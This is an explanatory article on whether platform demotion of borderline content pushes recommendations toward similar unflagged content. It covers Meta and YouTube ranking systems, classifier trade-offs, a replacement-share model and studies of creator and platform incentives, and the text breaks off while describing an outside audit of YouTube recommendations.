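# Does demoting borderline content push recommendations toward similar content that goes unflagged?

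## What demotion is, and the question it raises

Social media platforms delete posts that break their rules. They also demote some posts that break no rule, which means leaving them online but ranking them lower in feeds and recommendations, or keeping them out altogether. The best-known target of demotion is borderline content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them. Each platform defines for itself what counts as borderline. Facebook and YouTube announced policies of demoting such content in 2018 and 2019, and other large platforms have similar ones.

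A feed has a limited number of places, so when a demoted post drops out, another moves up. The replacement might be unrelated, such as a cooking video, or it might be very similar to the demoted post but missed by the platform's software. No published study has directly observed which posts fill the freed places, so it remains an open question whether demotion pushes recommendations toward similar, unflagged content.

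### How a recommender fills a feed

A recommender is software that picks and orders posts separately for each user. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, divides the process of suggesting posts into four steps. The software first gathers an inventory of public posts that it could show. It then collects signals, which are data such as how the user has engaged with similar posts. Models use these signals to predict how long the user will look at each post and whether they will like it, share it, or click the "X" to dismiss it. Finally, the software ranks the posts by their predicted value to that user.

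An older, undated Meta page on Feed ranking explains in more detail how the system orders posts from friends, groups and pages that the user already follows. Most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, so the order determines which ones they see. More than 100 prediction models contribute to a single "relevance score" for each post, and the system sorts by that score. It also applies variety rules so that one group or page does not supply several posts in a row. It adds suggested posts and advertisements last.

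YouTube's recommendation system relies heavily on similarities between viewers. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube's head of engineering explained that the system compares a person's viewing habits with those of similar people and suggests what those people watched. For example, if viewers of certain tennis videos also tend to enjoy jazz, the system may suggest jazz videos to a tennis fan. When YouTube demotes a video, the videos that replace it will therefore often be ones that the same audience watches, and some of those may be borderline too.

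Other rules can break up that line, however. In an example from YouTube's post, someone watching a video about the COVID-19 vaccine should see reports from established news outlets in the "Up Next" panel, along with a comedy sketch or a talk chosen from their viewing history. So the structure of a recommender makes it plausible, but not certain, that similar content will replace what is demoted.

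Demotion can enter this process at two points. Meta excludes posts that go against its Recommendation Guidelines, a separate set of rules for what it will suggest, from the inventory at the start, and no prediction of engagement can bring them back. A post can also stay in the inventory with a lower score. According to the older Meta page, the system combines a prediction that a post is problematic with all its other predictions to produce the final order. If a demotion halves a post's score from 90 to 45, the post falls behind a rival scoring 50 but still beats one scoring 40. Whether it loses its place therefore depends on which other posts are available for that user.

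A demoted post stays up, unlike a removed one. Demotion also differs from labelling, because a label (such as YouTube's panels about a publisher's government funding) adds information and need not change how far a post spreads. Meta's *Facebook Community Standards* separately provide for warning screens and for content that only adults may view. An age limit blocks some people entirely, whereas a demoted post remains available to everyone but is less likely to be shown to them. Platforms also combine these tools. Facebook said in July 2021 that it had both labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million pieces of COVID-19 content that its fact-checking partners had debunked.

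### Flagged and unflagged content

No company can have people watch everything its users upload, so platforms act on scores from classifiers, which are models trained to rate content for some property, such as being borderline. YouTube's 2021 post describes how the company builds one. Human evaluators judge, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Their combined answers give a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. YouTube then trains a model to imitate those judgments and applies it to every video on the site. According to its current help page, *External evaluators and recommendations*, YouTube still trains its recommendations on ratings from outside evaluators, who are not the people who enforce its rules on removal.

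Precision and recall describe how well a classifier works. In an invented collection of 10,000 videos, 100 are borderline. The classifier flags 80 videos, of which 60 are borderline. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are borderline, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of borderline videos that are flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. If the platform demotes every flagged video, it demotes 20 by mistake and leaves 40 borderline videos eligible for recommendation.

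If the platform lowered the score at which it flags a video, the classifier might flag 160 videos and catch 80 of the borderline ones. Recall would rise to 80%, but precision would fall to 50%, and the platform would demote 80 harmless videos instead of 20. Because of this trade-off, a platform that worries about wrongly suppressing people will knowingly leave some borderline material unflagged.

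That unflagged material could fill the freed places. The models that predict engagement score it like any other video, with no penalty. YouTube acknowledged the limit in its vaccine example, writing that viewers will not see misleading videos in the panel "to the extent that our system can detect them".

### Where the policy came from

Platforms demoted content before the practice became well known. YouTube dates its first use of demotion to 2011, when it built classifiers to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations, and it began demoting sensational tabloid material in 2015. Also in 2015, Facebook wrote about showing fewer hoaxes. But *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, published by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 15 November 2018, made the argument that established borderline content as its own category.

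Zuckerberg reported that, according to the company's research, people on average engage more with content as it gets closer to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. This pattern appeared in almost every category, from revealing photographs just short of nudity to offensive posts just short of hate speech. It seemed to hold wherever the company set the limit.

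If this last claim is right, a stricter rule only moves the peak, since posts just inside the new line will draw the extra engagement and creators will have the same reason to make them. Zuckerberg argued that moving the line would therefore not change the incentive. In his essay, he proposed training AI systems to detect borderline content and reducing its distribution as it becomes more sensational, so that creators lose reach as they approach the line.

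Demotion reduces a post's distribution according to the classifier's score, so a sensational post that scores low keeps its full distribution and is still as appealing to its audience. Taken at face value, Facebook's curve is therefore a reason to demote borderline content, but also a reason to expect that whatever the classifier misses will rank well.

The essay illustrated the curve with diagrams, but Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, observed that they "look mathematical but are not". YouTube disputes the general claim. In its 2021 post, it reported no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and noted that flat-earth videos get far fewer views each than videos saying the Earth is round. That comparison is weak, because views depend on recommendations and YouTube had by then been demoting flat-earth videos for more than two years.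 YouTube provides better evidence in its statement that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid material. The replacements held viewers at least as well, but the figure doesn't show what they were.

An average over all viewers is the wrong measure for judging what replaces demoted videos. YouTube also found that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of its viewers. Because feeds are personalized, demotion should mostly free places in the feeds of people whose history suggested they would watch such material. In those feeds, similar videos may rank high even if most viewers find them off-putting.

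On 25 January 2019, two months after Zuckerberg's essay, YouTube announced in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* that it would start recommending borderline videos less often, along with videos whose false information could do viewers harm. Its examples were phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would apply to less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos would stay available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube started with a very small set of videos in the United States and extended the policy to all its markets by March 2021. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019), by December 2019 the company had made over 30 changes and cut watch time of such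 content from non-subscribed recommendations in the United States by 70%. Outside researchers have tried to check this claim.

### A loosely defined target

Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research and Cornell University, prefers to call all this "reduction". The word "borderline" suggests that complicated social behaviour can be placed on a single line from acceptable to unacceptable, with a rule marking a clear cutoff. It also makes the practice sound close to removal. In Gillespie's view, reduction is more like a recommender's everyday decisions about what to emphasise, except that the signal is negative. Users' term, "shadowbanning", fits poorly too. It originally meant making someone's posts invisible to everybody else without telling them, and platforms can truthfully deny doing that while limiting a post's reach in subtler ways.

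Gillespie also asks why a company would reduce content instead of removing it. Reduction attracts fewer accusations of censorship and lets a platform keep earning money from people who seek the material out. (YouTube denies this financial motive, saying that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos.) It also spares the company from having to write an explicit rule, which helps when a conspiracy theory changes every week or when people design their posts to evade prohibitions. But reduction makes the company less accountable. A removed post leaves a notice or a gap, whereas a reduced post just spreads less, and nobody outside the company can tell how far it would otherwise have spread.

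The definition of borderline content has been loose from the start. In 2019, a YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company relies on outside evaluators to decide what is borderline, whom it asked to look for unsubstantiated conspiracy theories and verifiably inaccurate information. The article *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values*, which deals with terrorist and extremist material, criticises existing definitions as vague. Such definitions give users no fair warning of what a platform may demote and place few limits on moderators' discretion.

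Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "borderline" either. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) uses the term for content that reinforces a disinformation narrative without making an outright false claim, regardless of any platform's rules. It classed about 27% of its YouTube sample as problematic, a category that combines outright misinformation with borderline and abusive content. A June 2025 copy of a YouTube page on harmful content put borderline content at a fraction of 1% of what people watch. The two figures use different definitions and samples, so neither refutes the other.

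This disagreement matters because a classifier's recall can't be calculated until someone defines what it should have caught. A video that hints at a conspiracy without asserting it might be acceptable by YouTube's standard, so that recommending it would be no error, but could count as unflagged borderline content by Science Feedback's. Any estimate of how much similar unflagged content replaces demoted videos therefore depends on which standard the researcher picks.

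### How the policy has changed

Facebook first published its list of demoted content in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (September 2021). The changelog for Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* records several removals since then. In June 2023, the company stopped demoting borderline content about vaccines. In October 2023, it deleted the general guideline on borderline content, explaining that it now takes "a personalized ranking approach" to such content. In July 2025, it removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health content, unoriginal news articles, posts with suspicious virality, and content from people who repeatedly break the rules. Meta again cited personalised ranking for one of the fourteen, on comments that users are likely to report or hide, but gave no reason for removing the other thirteen.

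Meta still demotes borderline content, although it deleted its borderline guideline. The July 2025 version of *Types of Content We Demote* lists sexually suggestive poses, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images among the content whose distribution Meta may reduce. Meta now makes this content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it", while the demotions that remain in the guidelines apply to everyone. This changes the replacement problem considerably. Someone who dislikes gory images probably has few similar images ranked high enough to replace a demoted one. For someone who likes them, Meta may not demote any, so there would be no place to fill. Findings from when Meta demoted borderline content for everyone may not apply to Facebook today.

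YouTube's position is less clear. An archived copy of its recommendations page from January 2022 uses the term "borderline" content, and the June 2025 page on harmful content still gave a goal of keeping views of non-subscribed, recommended borderline content below 0.5%. YouTube's *Recommendations*, as it stood in June 2026, does not use the word and refers instead to a channel's reputation and quality, which help determine "how, when, and to whom" its content can surface. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, found similarly softened wording in Google and YouTube's risk report under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, where "misinformation" had become "misleading information" and "authoritative sources" had become "high-quality sources".

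A change in wording is poor evidence of a change in ranking. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, still lists curbing the spread of harmful misinformation among the company's methods, though in text carried over from an earlier report. Demotion is certainly still in use. *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* (Rijo, 2026) covers a new demotion of unoriginal short videos, for which YouTube provides no screen where creators can check their status.

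### The question, stated exactly

When a platform demotes the borderline content that its classifier flags, does unflagged borderline content receive a larger share of recommendations or views than it would have without the demotion? Figures from before the demotion give only a rough estimate of what would have happened without it, because an election or an epidemic can increase the amount of unflagged borderline content regardless of how the platform ranks it.

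Unflagged content could gain from demotion in three ways. The most direct is that when a flagged post drops in a user's ranking, the next post moves up, and that post may be similar. This doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour, and the effect would appear in the recommendations themselves as soon as the demotion took hold.

Creators may also adjust what they make. Zuckerberg expected them to turn away from provocative content once demotion reduced its reach, and some presumably would. Others could keep the message and change the wording, title or images until the classifier no longer flags the result. This takes longer, since creators first have to notice, without being told, that their reach has fallen. The reworked posts would also increase the supply of unflagged material for all users, including those who had never received the demoted posts.

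Finally, viewers may look for the missing content themselves. YouTube left demoted videos in search results and in subscribers' recommendations, and by 2021 borderline content got most of its views from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. One such source is links from other sites, which Tubefilter (2022) noted are unaffected by demotion. YouTube was then considering whether to disable sharing for borderline videos. A viewer who searches for a missing topic may also find videos that the classifier never flagged. Those first views come from search rather than recommendations, but they add to the viewer's watch history, which the recommender uses to choose later videos.

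Exposure to unflagged borderline content can rise while total borderline exposure falls. If ten flagged posts leave a feed and three unflagged borderline posts take some of their places, demotion has pushed recommendations toward unflagged material. It has still reduced total borderline exposure by seven posts, as it was meant to do. A company that measured only flagged posts would report a fall of ten. A study would need to find a rise in the total to show that the policy had backfired outright.

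## What models of ranking and of creators predict

A short formula covers the ten-post example above and every case like it. Let F be the share of all recommendations that goes to flagged content before demotion, and U the share that goes to unflagged borderline content. The platform then demotes everything flagged, so thoroughly that none of it appears. Some fraction of the freed places goes to unflagged borderline content. This fraction is the replacement share, written σ (sigma), and the new exposure of unflagged borderline content is

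U′ = U + σF

Total borderline exposure was U + F and is now U + σF, so it changes by −(1 − σ)F. Since σ can't exceed 1, the total can't rise. In the ten-post example, σ was 0.3.

Suppose, using invented figures, that flagged content takes 8% of recommendations, unflagged borderline content 12%, and harmless content the other 80%. If all the flagged content is removed, the simplest guess is that the remaining content fills the gap in proportion to the exposure it already had. Unflagged borderline content holds 12 of the remaining 92 points, so its share of the freed exposure is σ = U/(1 − F) = 0.12/0.92, or about 0.13. Its share of all recommendations, U′, is then 13.0%, a gain of about one point from the eight points removed.

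Now suppose that the ranker favours items similar to the demoted ones, and that σ is 0.6. Then U′ = 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 16.8%. Exposure to unflagged borderline content has risen by 40%, while total borderline exposure has fallen from 20% to 16.8%, so a critic could accurately report a rise and the platform a fall.

If a ranker filling freed places gives each point of unflagged borderline exposure a weight of w and each point of harmless exposure a weight of 1, then σ = wU/(wU + B), where B is the harmless exposure. With U at 12% and B at 80%, the ranker would have to favour similar items tenfold (w = 10) for σ to reach 0.6. That looks like a lot, even granting Facebook's claim that engagement rises as content nears the limit.

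But this calculation gives every viewer the same feed. If a fifth of viewers instead receive all the flagged content, their feeds could be 40% flagged, 30% unflagged borderline and 30% harmless content. Everyone else's feeds would contain no flagged content and 7.5% unflagged borderline content. Across all viewers, flagged content would still average 8% and unflagged borderline content 12%. Only the first group has places to refill, and proportional refilling in their feeds gives σ = 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, without any preference for similar items. A w of 1.5 is then enough to raise σ to 0.6. The figure of 0.13 is therefore probably too low for a personalised feed.

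Demotion also seldom removes all flagged exposure. The same formulas apply to whatever fraction it does remove. For example, removing 70% of the flagged 8 points would free 5.6 points. With σ at 0.6, unflagged exposure would reach 15.4%, and the total, including the remaining flagged content, would be 17.8%.

### Choosing what fills the gap

A platform has some control over σ, because it decides which posts may compete for a freed place. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, compared two ways of dealing with unwanted videos, using a month of viewing data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The data record when a viewer reported a video or asked not to see it. Both methods set a cutoff score that keeps the expected share of unwanted videos in a list of 20 below a chosen limit. One drops the videos below the cutoff, which shortens the list, and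 the other replaces them with videos that the same viewer has already watched and not reported.

Dropping videos sharply reduced the quality of the ranking, because the pool of candidates shrank. Replacing them preserved more of that quality, though viewers lost some new videos they might have liked. When the researchers allowed any previously watched, unreported video as a replacement, the share of unwanted content exceeded the limit, since people sometimes report a video only on the second viewing. Allowing only videos that the viewer had spent time on during the first viewing brought the share back under the limit.

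A platform that drew its replacements from a screened pool like this could push σ well below the proportional figure. An ordinary ranker that fills the gap with whatever it predicts will hold attention longest has less information for doing so, because viewers in the Kuaishou data watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they reported it.

De Toni and colleagues define an unwanted video as one that the viewer rejects. Someone who enjoys flat-earth videos will not report them, so that person's pool of "safe" replacements could be full of unflagged borderline material. The method protects people from content they dislike, whereas a general demotion policy is also meant to apply to people who like the demoted content.

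### When total harm rises

Exposure is an imperfect measure of harm because one view may do more harm than another. Suppose flagged content does an average harm of h₁ per view and unflagged borderline content does h₂, and count harmless content as zero. Full demotion removes harm of h₁F and adds harm of σh₂F, so total harm rises only if σh₂ is greater than h₁. For that to happen, unflagged borderline content would have to be more than 1.67 times as harmful per view as flagged content if σ is 0.6, and more than 7.7 times as harmful if σ is 0.13.

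This could happen if the classifier catches crude material but misses persuasive material. A video that declares the Earth flat is easy to recognise and probably convinces few people, while a calm talk that casts doubt on a vaccine by insinuation is harder to classify and might do more damage. This is conjecture, since the formula doesn't account for how harmful either kind is.

Poor precision is a more ordinary cause of the same result. The formula for total exposure holds only if everything flagged is borderline. If only a fraction p of flagged exposure is borderline, demotion removes pF of borderline exposure and returns σF, so the total rises whenever σ is greater than p. With a precision of 75%, as in the earlier classifier example, and F and U still at 8% and 12%, borderline exposure starts at 18%. It falls to 16.8% if σ is 0.6, but rises to 18.4% if σ is 0.8, because borderline videos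 replace some of the harmless ones that were demoted.

So demotion can backfire even if no one changes their behaviour and the missed videos are no worse than the flagged ones. This happens only if the classifier makes many mistakes and the feed refills mostly with similar material. Lowering the flagging threshold increases this risk by making flags less precise, but also reduces it by leaving fewer unflagged borderline videos to take the freed places.

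### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that total viewing stays fixed. If people watch less once the flagged videos disappear, borderline views fall by more than their share of viewing does, and by less if people watch more. This correction is probably small. If σ is 0.6 and every flagged video is truly borderline, total viewing would have to grow by 19% for borderline views to return to their old level. YouTube reported a gain in watch time of only 0.5% after its tabloid demotion.

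Changes in users' tastes could matter more. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included researchers at Meta, models a recommender that never shows harmful items. At each step, a user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses from all items, including harmful ones. If tastes never change, the recommendations most likely to be clicked are also the safest, because a user who accepts a recommendation does not look elsewhere.

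That stops being true once each choice pulls the user's tastes a little toward the item chosen. A recommendation can then get a click today and still move the user closer to harmful items. Chee and colleagues tested this with simulated users based on film ratings, counting a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any of its content "severe". For science fiction, users ended up choosing harmful films 5.4% of the time under a policy that assumed fixed tastes, and 3.7% under one that anticipated the drift. They also accepted the second policy's recommendations more often (81% against 75%). For fantasy films, the difference in harmful choices was smaller (4.0% against 3.4%). The ratings gave the simulated users realistic starting tastes, but the researchers had to assume how fast those tastes would drift.

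In this model, a viewer may end up searching for demoted material whether the video that replaces it is similar or unrelated. An unflagged borderline video resembles the flagged one, so a viewer who accepts it moves toward the demoted material and becomes more likely to search for it. A cooking video would not have that effect, but a viewer with no interest in cooking may reject it and search anyway. A somewhat similar but harmless replacement might work better than a completely unrelated one.

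Recommenders also learn from viewing they cause. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes a simulated online shop whose recommender is periodically retrained on purchases it has influenced. Individual shoppers came to buy a wider range of products, but under most of the recommenders tested, overall demand became concentrated on fewer items. Retraining after a demotion could also move σ in either direction. Viewers might watch the unflagged replacements, which retraining would count as demand, or their histories might gradually fill with other things. The simulation models a shop rather than a feed and includes no demotion, so it doesn't show which is more likely. Because retraining could change σ over time, any estimate from the first days after a change should be treated with distrust.

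### Moderation without a content classifier

A system that never examines content would not split posts into flagged and unflagged. Li, Kang and De Bie (2024), in *Content-Agnostic Moderation for Stance-Neutral Recommendations*, designed moderators that use only the record of which items the recommender has shown to whom. They addressed political stance rather than borderline content, and aimed to spread recommendations evenly across left, centre and right.

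Their two new designs look for groups of users and items that the recommender keeps matching with each other. When a group is very tight, the moderator replaces the lowest-ranked of the five items chosen for each user in it with an item from another group, picked either at random or for its closeness to the user's tastes. This blocks the most direct kind of replacement, in which another item from the same group takes the freed place.

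Li and colleagues first proved that no method of this type can guarantee a particular mix of stances. Two sets of recommendations can contain different stances but have identical patterns of clicks and exposure. A moderator that uses only these patterns must treat both sets the same way, even though they need different corrections.

They then ran simulations with 100 users, 3,000 articles and 60 rounds of recommendations. For comparison, they included a method that gives every article an equal quota of exposure and another that limits the exposure of popular articles. The table gives their results for a recommender that has perfect information about users' tastes, first with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and then with 80% of articles from the left. Distance measures how far the recommendations are from an even spread of stances, so lower is better.

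| Method | Distance, balanced supply | Loss in click rate | Distance, 80% left | Loss in click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.201 | – | 0.255 | – |
| Equal quotas | 0.109 | 24.8% | 0.364 | 22.5% |
| Limit on popular articles | 0.108 | 13.3% | 0.298 | 13.9% |
| Random substitutes | 0.131 | 12.7% | 0.220 | 11.4% |
| Similar substitutes | 0.126 | 12.1% | 0.188 | 10.4% |

With a balanced supply, all four methods helped. When most articles came from the left, the quotas and the limit on popular articles made the imbalance worse, because giving every article equal exposure gives more exposure to the side with more articles. The substitution methods still helped with this lopsided supply when the recommender was accurate, but neither made a significant difference to the overall spread when it was less accurate, because there are no clear groups to break up if the recommender hasn't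 learned people's tastes.

These designs probably couldn't replace demotion. Li and colleagues wanted equal exposure for each stance, whereas a platform that demotes borderline content wants to reduce exposure to it. Their moderator would remove borderline videos from an enthusiast's feed, but it could also add them to the feeds of people in other tight groups who had never received any. The method also reduced clicks by more than a tenth with the accurate recommender. It might be more useful as a supplement, applied only to the places in the feed that demotion has freed.

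### Creators who move to the line

Everything so far takes the supply of posts as given. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model creators who adjust their posts to a filter. A creator has something to say, x, and publishes a version of it, z. The post earns more the further it goes in the direction of a current trend, e, but every departure from the original has a cost, which grows with the square of the distance. For a post that passes the filter, the creator's payoff is

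z·e − c‖z − x‖²

where c sets how costly it is to change the post. A blocked post earns nothing, and the creator still bears the cost of any change.

In one dimension, for a creator who starts at x and publishes at z, each further unit toward the trend adds e to the payoff and subtracts 2c(z − x). Without a filter, the creator stops where the two are equal, at z = x + e/(2c). Suppose e is 1 and c is 0.5, so that every creator wants to move up by 1, and the filter blocks everything above 1.2. A creator who starts at 0.5 would publish at 1.5 without the filter, but now stops at 1.2, and the payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.955. A creator who starts at 1.6 is already above the limit and would earn nothing by publishing there, so this creator tones the post down to 1.2, for a payoff of 1.12.

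With these numbers, every creator who starts between 0.2 and about 2.75 publishes at 1.2. Those who start below 0.2 can make the full shift and stay under the line. Those who start above 2.75 would lose more by toning the post down than they could gain, so they leave it as it is and the filter blocks it. Posts that would otherwise have spread from 1.2 to 3.75 are instead all at 1.2, just inside the line.

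The filter appears to produce unflagged borderline content, yet the paper's Proposition 2 states that a filter never increases distortion. Both are true because Ahmadi and colleagues define distortion as the squared distance between what a creator meant to say and what the creator published. The creator at 0.5 moves by 0.7 instead of 1, so distortion falls from 1 to 0.49. For creators who start over the line, they set distortion to zero, on the grounds that pulling those creators back is beneficial. The proposition therefore covers creators' sincerity but not the effect of their posts on viewers. Ahmadi and colleagues also recommend placing the line so that a large fraction of content lies near it, because a filter restrains the most people there.

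Both creators publish at 1.2 instead of 1.5 and 2.6 respectively, so the posts at the line are milder than they would have been. As in the refilling example, unflagged borderline content increases even though content improves overall. But this conclusion depends on using one scale for both the filter's score and the harm to viewers. The authors note that real users disguise posts by manipulating hashtags or obscuring key terms. This lowers the score without changing the message.

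The model also blocks posts outright, whereas demotion leaves them some reach. As an illustration, suppose we extend the model so that a post over the line keeps a fraction r of its reach and earns r times as much. If the creator at 1.6 stays over the line, the best choice is to publish at 1.6 + r, for a payoff of 1.6r + 0.5r². Publishing at the line gives a payoff of 1.12, which is better only if r is below about 0.59. Halving the reach of demoted posts would therefore bring this creator down to the line, but cutting it by a third would not.

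The creator at 0.5 is much easier to deter. This creator gains from crossing the line only if the post keeps more than 97% of its reach, so almost any demotion holds the creator at 1.2. Mild demotion therefore stops moderate creators at the line but does not bring back those who started beyond it.

A gradual loss of reach, as Zuckerberg proposed, gives creators less incentive to cluster at one point. Suppose posts have full reach up to 1.2 and lose 5 percentage points for every 0.1 beyond it, so a post at 2.2 keeps half. Only creators who start between 0.2 and 0.8 now stop exactly at the line. The creator at 1.6 publishes there and keeps 80% of the reach. A gradual penalty therefore produces less material just under the line but leaves more above it in circulation.

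No one has measured e or c for real creators, and Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data. The creators in their model also know exactly where the line is. Real creators would have to guess, so their posts would probably scatter around the line instead of stopping at it.

### Platforms that move the line

A platform can also change its extremeness threshold for removing posts as its moderation tools improve. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a profit-seeking platform whose users range from 0 to 1 in extremeness. More extreme users gain more from posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform tries to remove every post above its threshold. Its tool removes posts above the threshold with probability ½ + k and mistakenly removes posts below it with probability ½ − k, where k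 ranges from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to ½ (perfect). At k = 0.3, it would remove 80% of the posts above the threshold and 20% of those below.

In the model, once the tool is accurate enough, improving it further leads the platform to relax its standard, and what remains becomes more extreme on average. This happens because an accurate tool can keep moderate users happy with less pruning, and the platform earns revenue from each extreme user it no longer prunes.

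This is a reason to doubt that a better classifier alone would solve the replacement problem. If the line stays fixed, higher recall leaves less unflagged borderline content to replace what is demoted. But if the platform responds by moving the line, some of the content it used to target becomes acceptable. The classifier could then have excellent recall against the new line while content similar to what it flags spreads.

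A platform funded by advertising may not even want a perfect tool, however cheap. Its revenue depends on how many users it has, and the extreme users it keeps with a slightly inaccurate tool outnumber the moderate users it loses. In the paper's numerical example, the advertising platform's profit rises with accuracy, peaks before the tool is perfect, then declines. This pattern occurs only when users don't much mind the platform removing their posts. A platform funded by subscriptions always prefers the perfect tool, because it can charge users more for a better product.

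These results come from a model of removal in which every user reads everything that remains. The model has no ranking, so no post moves up to replace a removed one. Demotion might also upset users less than removal does. Liu and colleagues compared the written policies of 103 platforms and found that platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. That fits their account of how revenue affects strictness, but it doesn't test their claims about accuracy.

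### Creators who stop posting

People also have to make the harmless posts that could fill a gap. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform with a larger and a smaller ideological group, each containing toxic and civil users. The platform removes a fraction of toxic posts before anyone sees them. Every surviving post then reaches more readers, by the same amount whatever it contains, so this is proportional refilling. If toxic users make up no more than two thirds of the population, stricter moderation always reduces the amount of toxic content that survives.

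The larger audience can discourage civil creators, because some of the new readers belong to the other group and may react with hostility even to a polite post. The outcome depends on how much weight, from 0 to 1, readers give to ideology rather than tone. Suppose 60% of users belong to the larger group, and a hostile reaction discourages a creator as much as a friendly one encourages them. If the weight on ideology is below about 0.42, stricter moderation leads civil creators in both groups to post more. If it is above about 0.63, they post less. In between, civil creators in the majority post more and those in the minority withdraw.

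If civil creators withdraw, σ rises. In the original example, with 12% unflagged borderline content, 80% harmless content and proportional refilling, U′ was 13.0%. If a tenth of the harmless content also disappeared, reducing it from 80 points to 72, U′ would be 14.3%. The increase is modest, and total borderline exposure would still be well below the original 20%. The loss of the minority's voice may be a greater concern than the extra borderline content.

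Bao and Liu's finding that toxic content always falls should not settle the question for borderline content. They give every toxic post the same chance of removal, whereas the question about demotion is what happens when one kind of content reliably goes unflagged. In their main model, every surviving post also reaches an equally wide audience. When they added personalised feeds, they found that toxicity could revive within ideological groups. Personalised feeds are also where similar content is most likely to replace demoted posts.

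The quality of the replacements may change too. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators compete for recommendations by investing in quality and by using easier tricks such as clickbait, both of which raise engagement. Viewers won't consume a post if the tricks outweigh the quality, so a creator who relies on tricks must also supply enough quality to make up for them. When tricks take more effort, creators use fewer of them and need less quality to compensate, so the average quality of what people consume can fall. *Clickbait vs. Quality* tests part of the model on Twitter data and finds, as predicted, that posts with more quality also tended to contain more tricks.

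Demotion penalizes some sensational tricks, so the posts that replace demoted ones might be less manipulative but also less worth watching. However, Immorlica and colleagues use "quality" to mean effort that viewers value, not accuracy, so a lavish and well-edited conspiracy film could count as high quality.

### Conditions without a value for σ

Theory can establish the conditions necessary for demotion to backfire. When the supply of posts and the amount of viewing are fixed, total borderline exposure rises only if σ exceeds the classifier's precision. This result is arithmetic, so no data could overturn it. The results about creators and platforms also follow strictly from their assumptions, but those assumptions are about how people behave and could be wrong.

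Theory can't determine the value of σ. The values 0.13, 0.5 and 0.6 came from different assumptions about who had been receiving the flagged content and what the ranker favoured, and a real platform could match any of them or none.

Researchers could at least calculate σ for a simulated platform. *CoSimRec* (2026) describes a suitable method, designed to measure how far coordinated accounts can push their chosen content into other people's feeds. Each simulation runs twice with the same users, items, recommender and random seed, but the coordinated accounts are active in only one run. Any difference in the chosen content's share of recommendations is due to those accounts. Running a simulation with and without demotion would similarly isolate demotion's effect on unflagged borderline content. The result would still depend on how the simulated viewers and ranker were programmed.

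*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviewed models of how recommenders and their users affect each other. It found that researchers had mostly modelled viewers and creators separately, and had done more to anticipate effects on society than to monitor real systems. Both gaps are a problem here. Viewers' tastes and creators' output jointly determine σ, so a model of either one alone will miss part of it. A platform can record recommendations, clicks and uploads, but it has to infer a viewer's tastes or a creator's willingness to change a post. Estimating σ needs only data the platform can record, provided that someone can compare feeds with the demotion on and off.

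## Outside audits of recommendations after YouTube's 2019 change

YouTube first published a figure for the effect of its demotion policy in June 2019, when *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time of borderline content from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States. In December, the company reported a 70% drop on a narrower measure, which covered only recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, that figure compares average watch time from 17 September to 14 October with the level when YouTube first acted in January.

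YouTube spokespeople later quoted these figures more loosely, applying them to views instead of watch time. One did this with the 50% figure in August 2019, and another with the 70% figure by February 2021. Both statements appear in *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work*, a list of YouTube's replies to its critics kept until July 2021 by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla pointed out that YouTube had released no data to support the 70% figure.

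Even if the figure is exact, readers can learn little from it about what replaced the demoted videos. YouTube did not say whether it counted only videos its classifier had flagged or also estimated how many the classifier had missed. The two methods could give very different results. In the invented example from the previous section, removing 70% of flagged exposure reduced total borderline exposure by only 11% when σ was 0.6.

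### A year of recommendations beside news videos

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the company's claims from outside in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Chaslot had helped build YouTube's recommender as an engineer at Google. The researchers started collecting recommendations in October 2018, three months before YouTube announced the policy, so they could compare them before and after it.

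The researchers began with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels and looked at which other channels YouTube recommended beside each one's latest videos. They added the most recommended channel, repeated the process until they had 12,000, and kept a cluster of 1,103 that dealt with news and information. They added another 43 by hand. By the end of the study, 1,080 of these channels were still active. Every day until February 2020, the researchers' software opened the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 "watch next" recommendations. They analysed the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day, for a total of more than 8 million recommendations.

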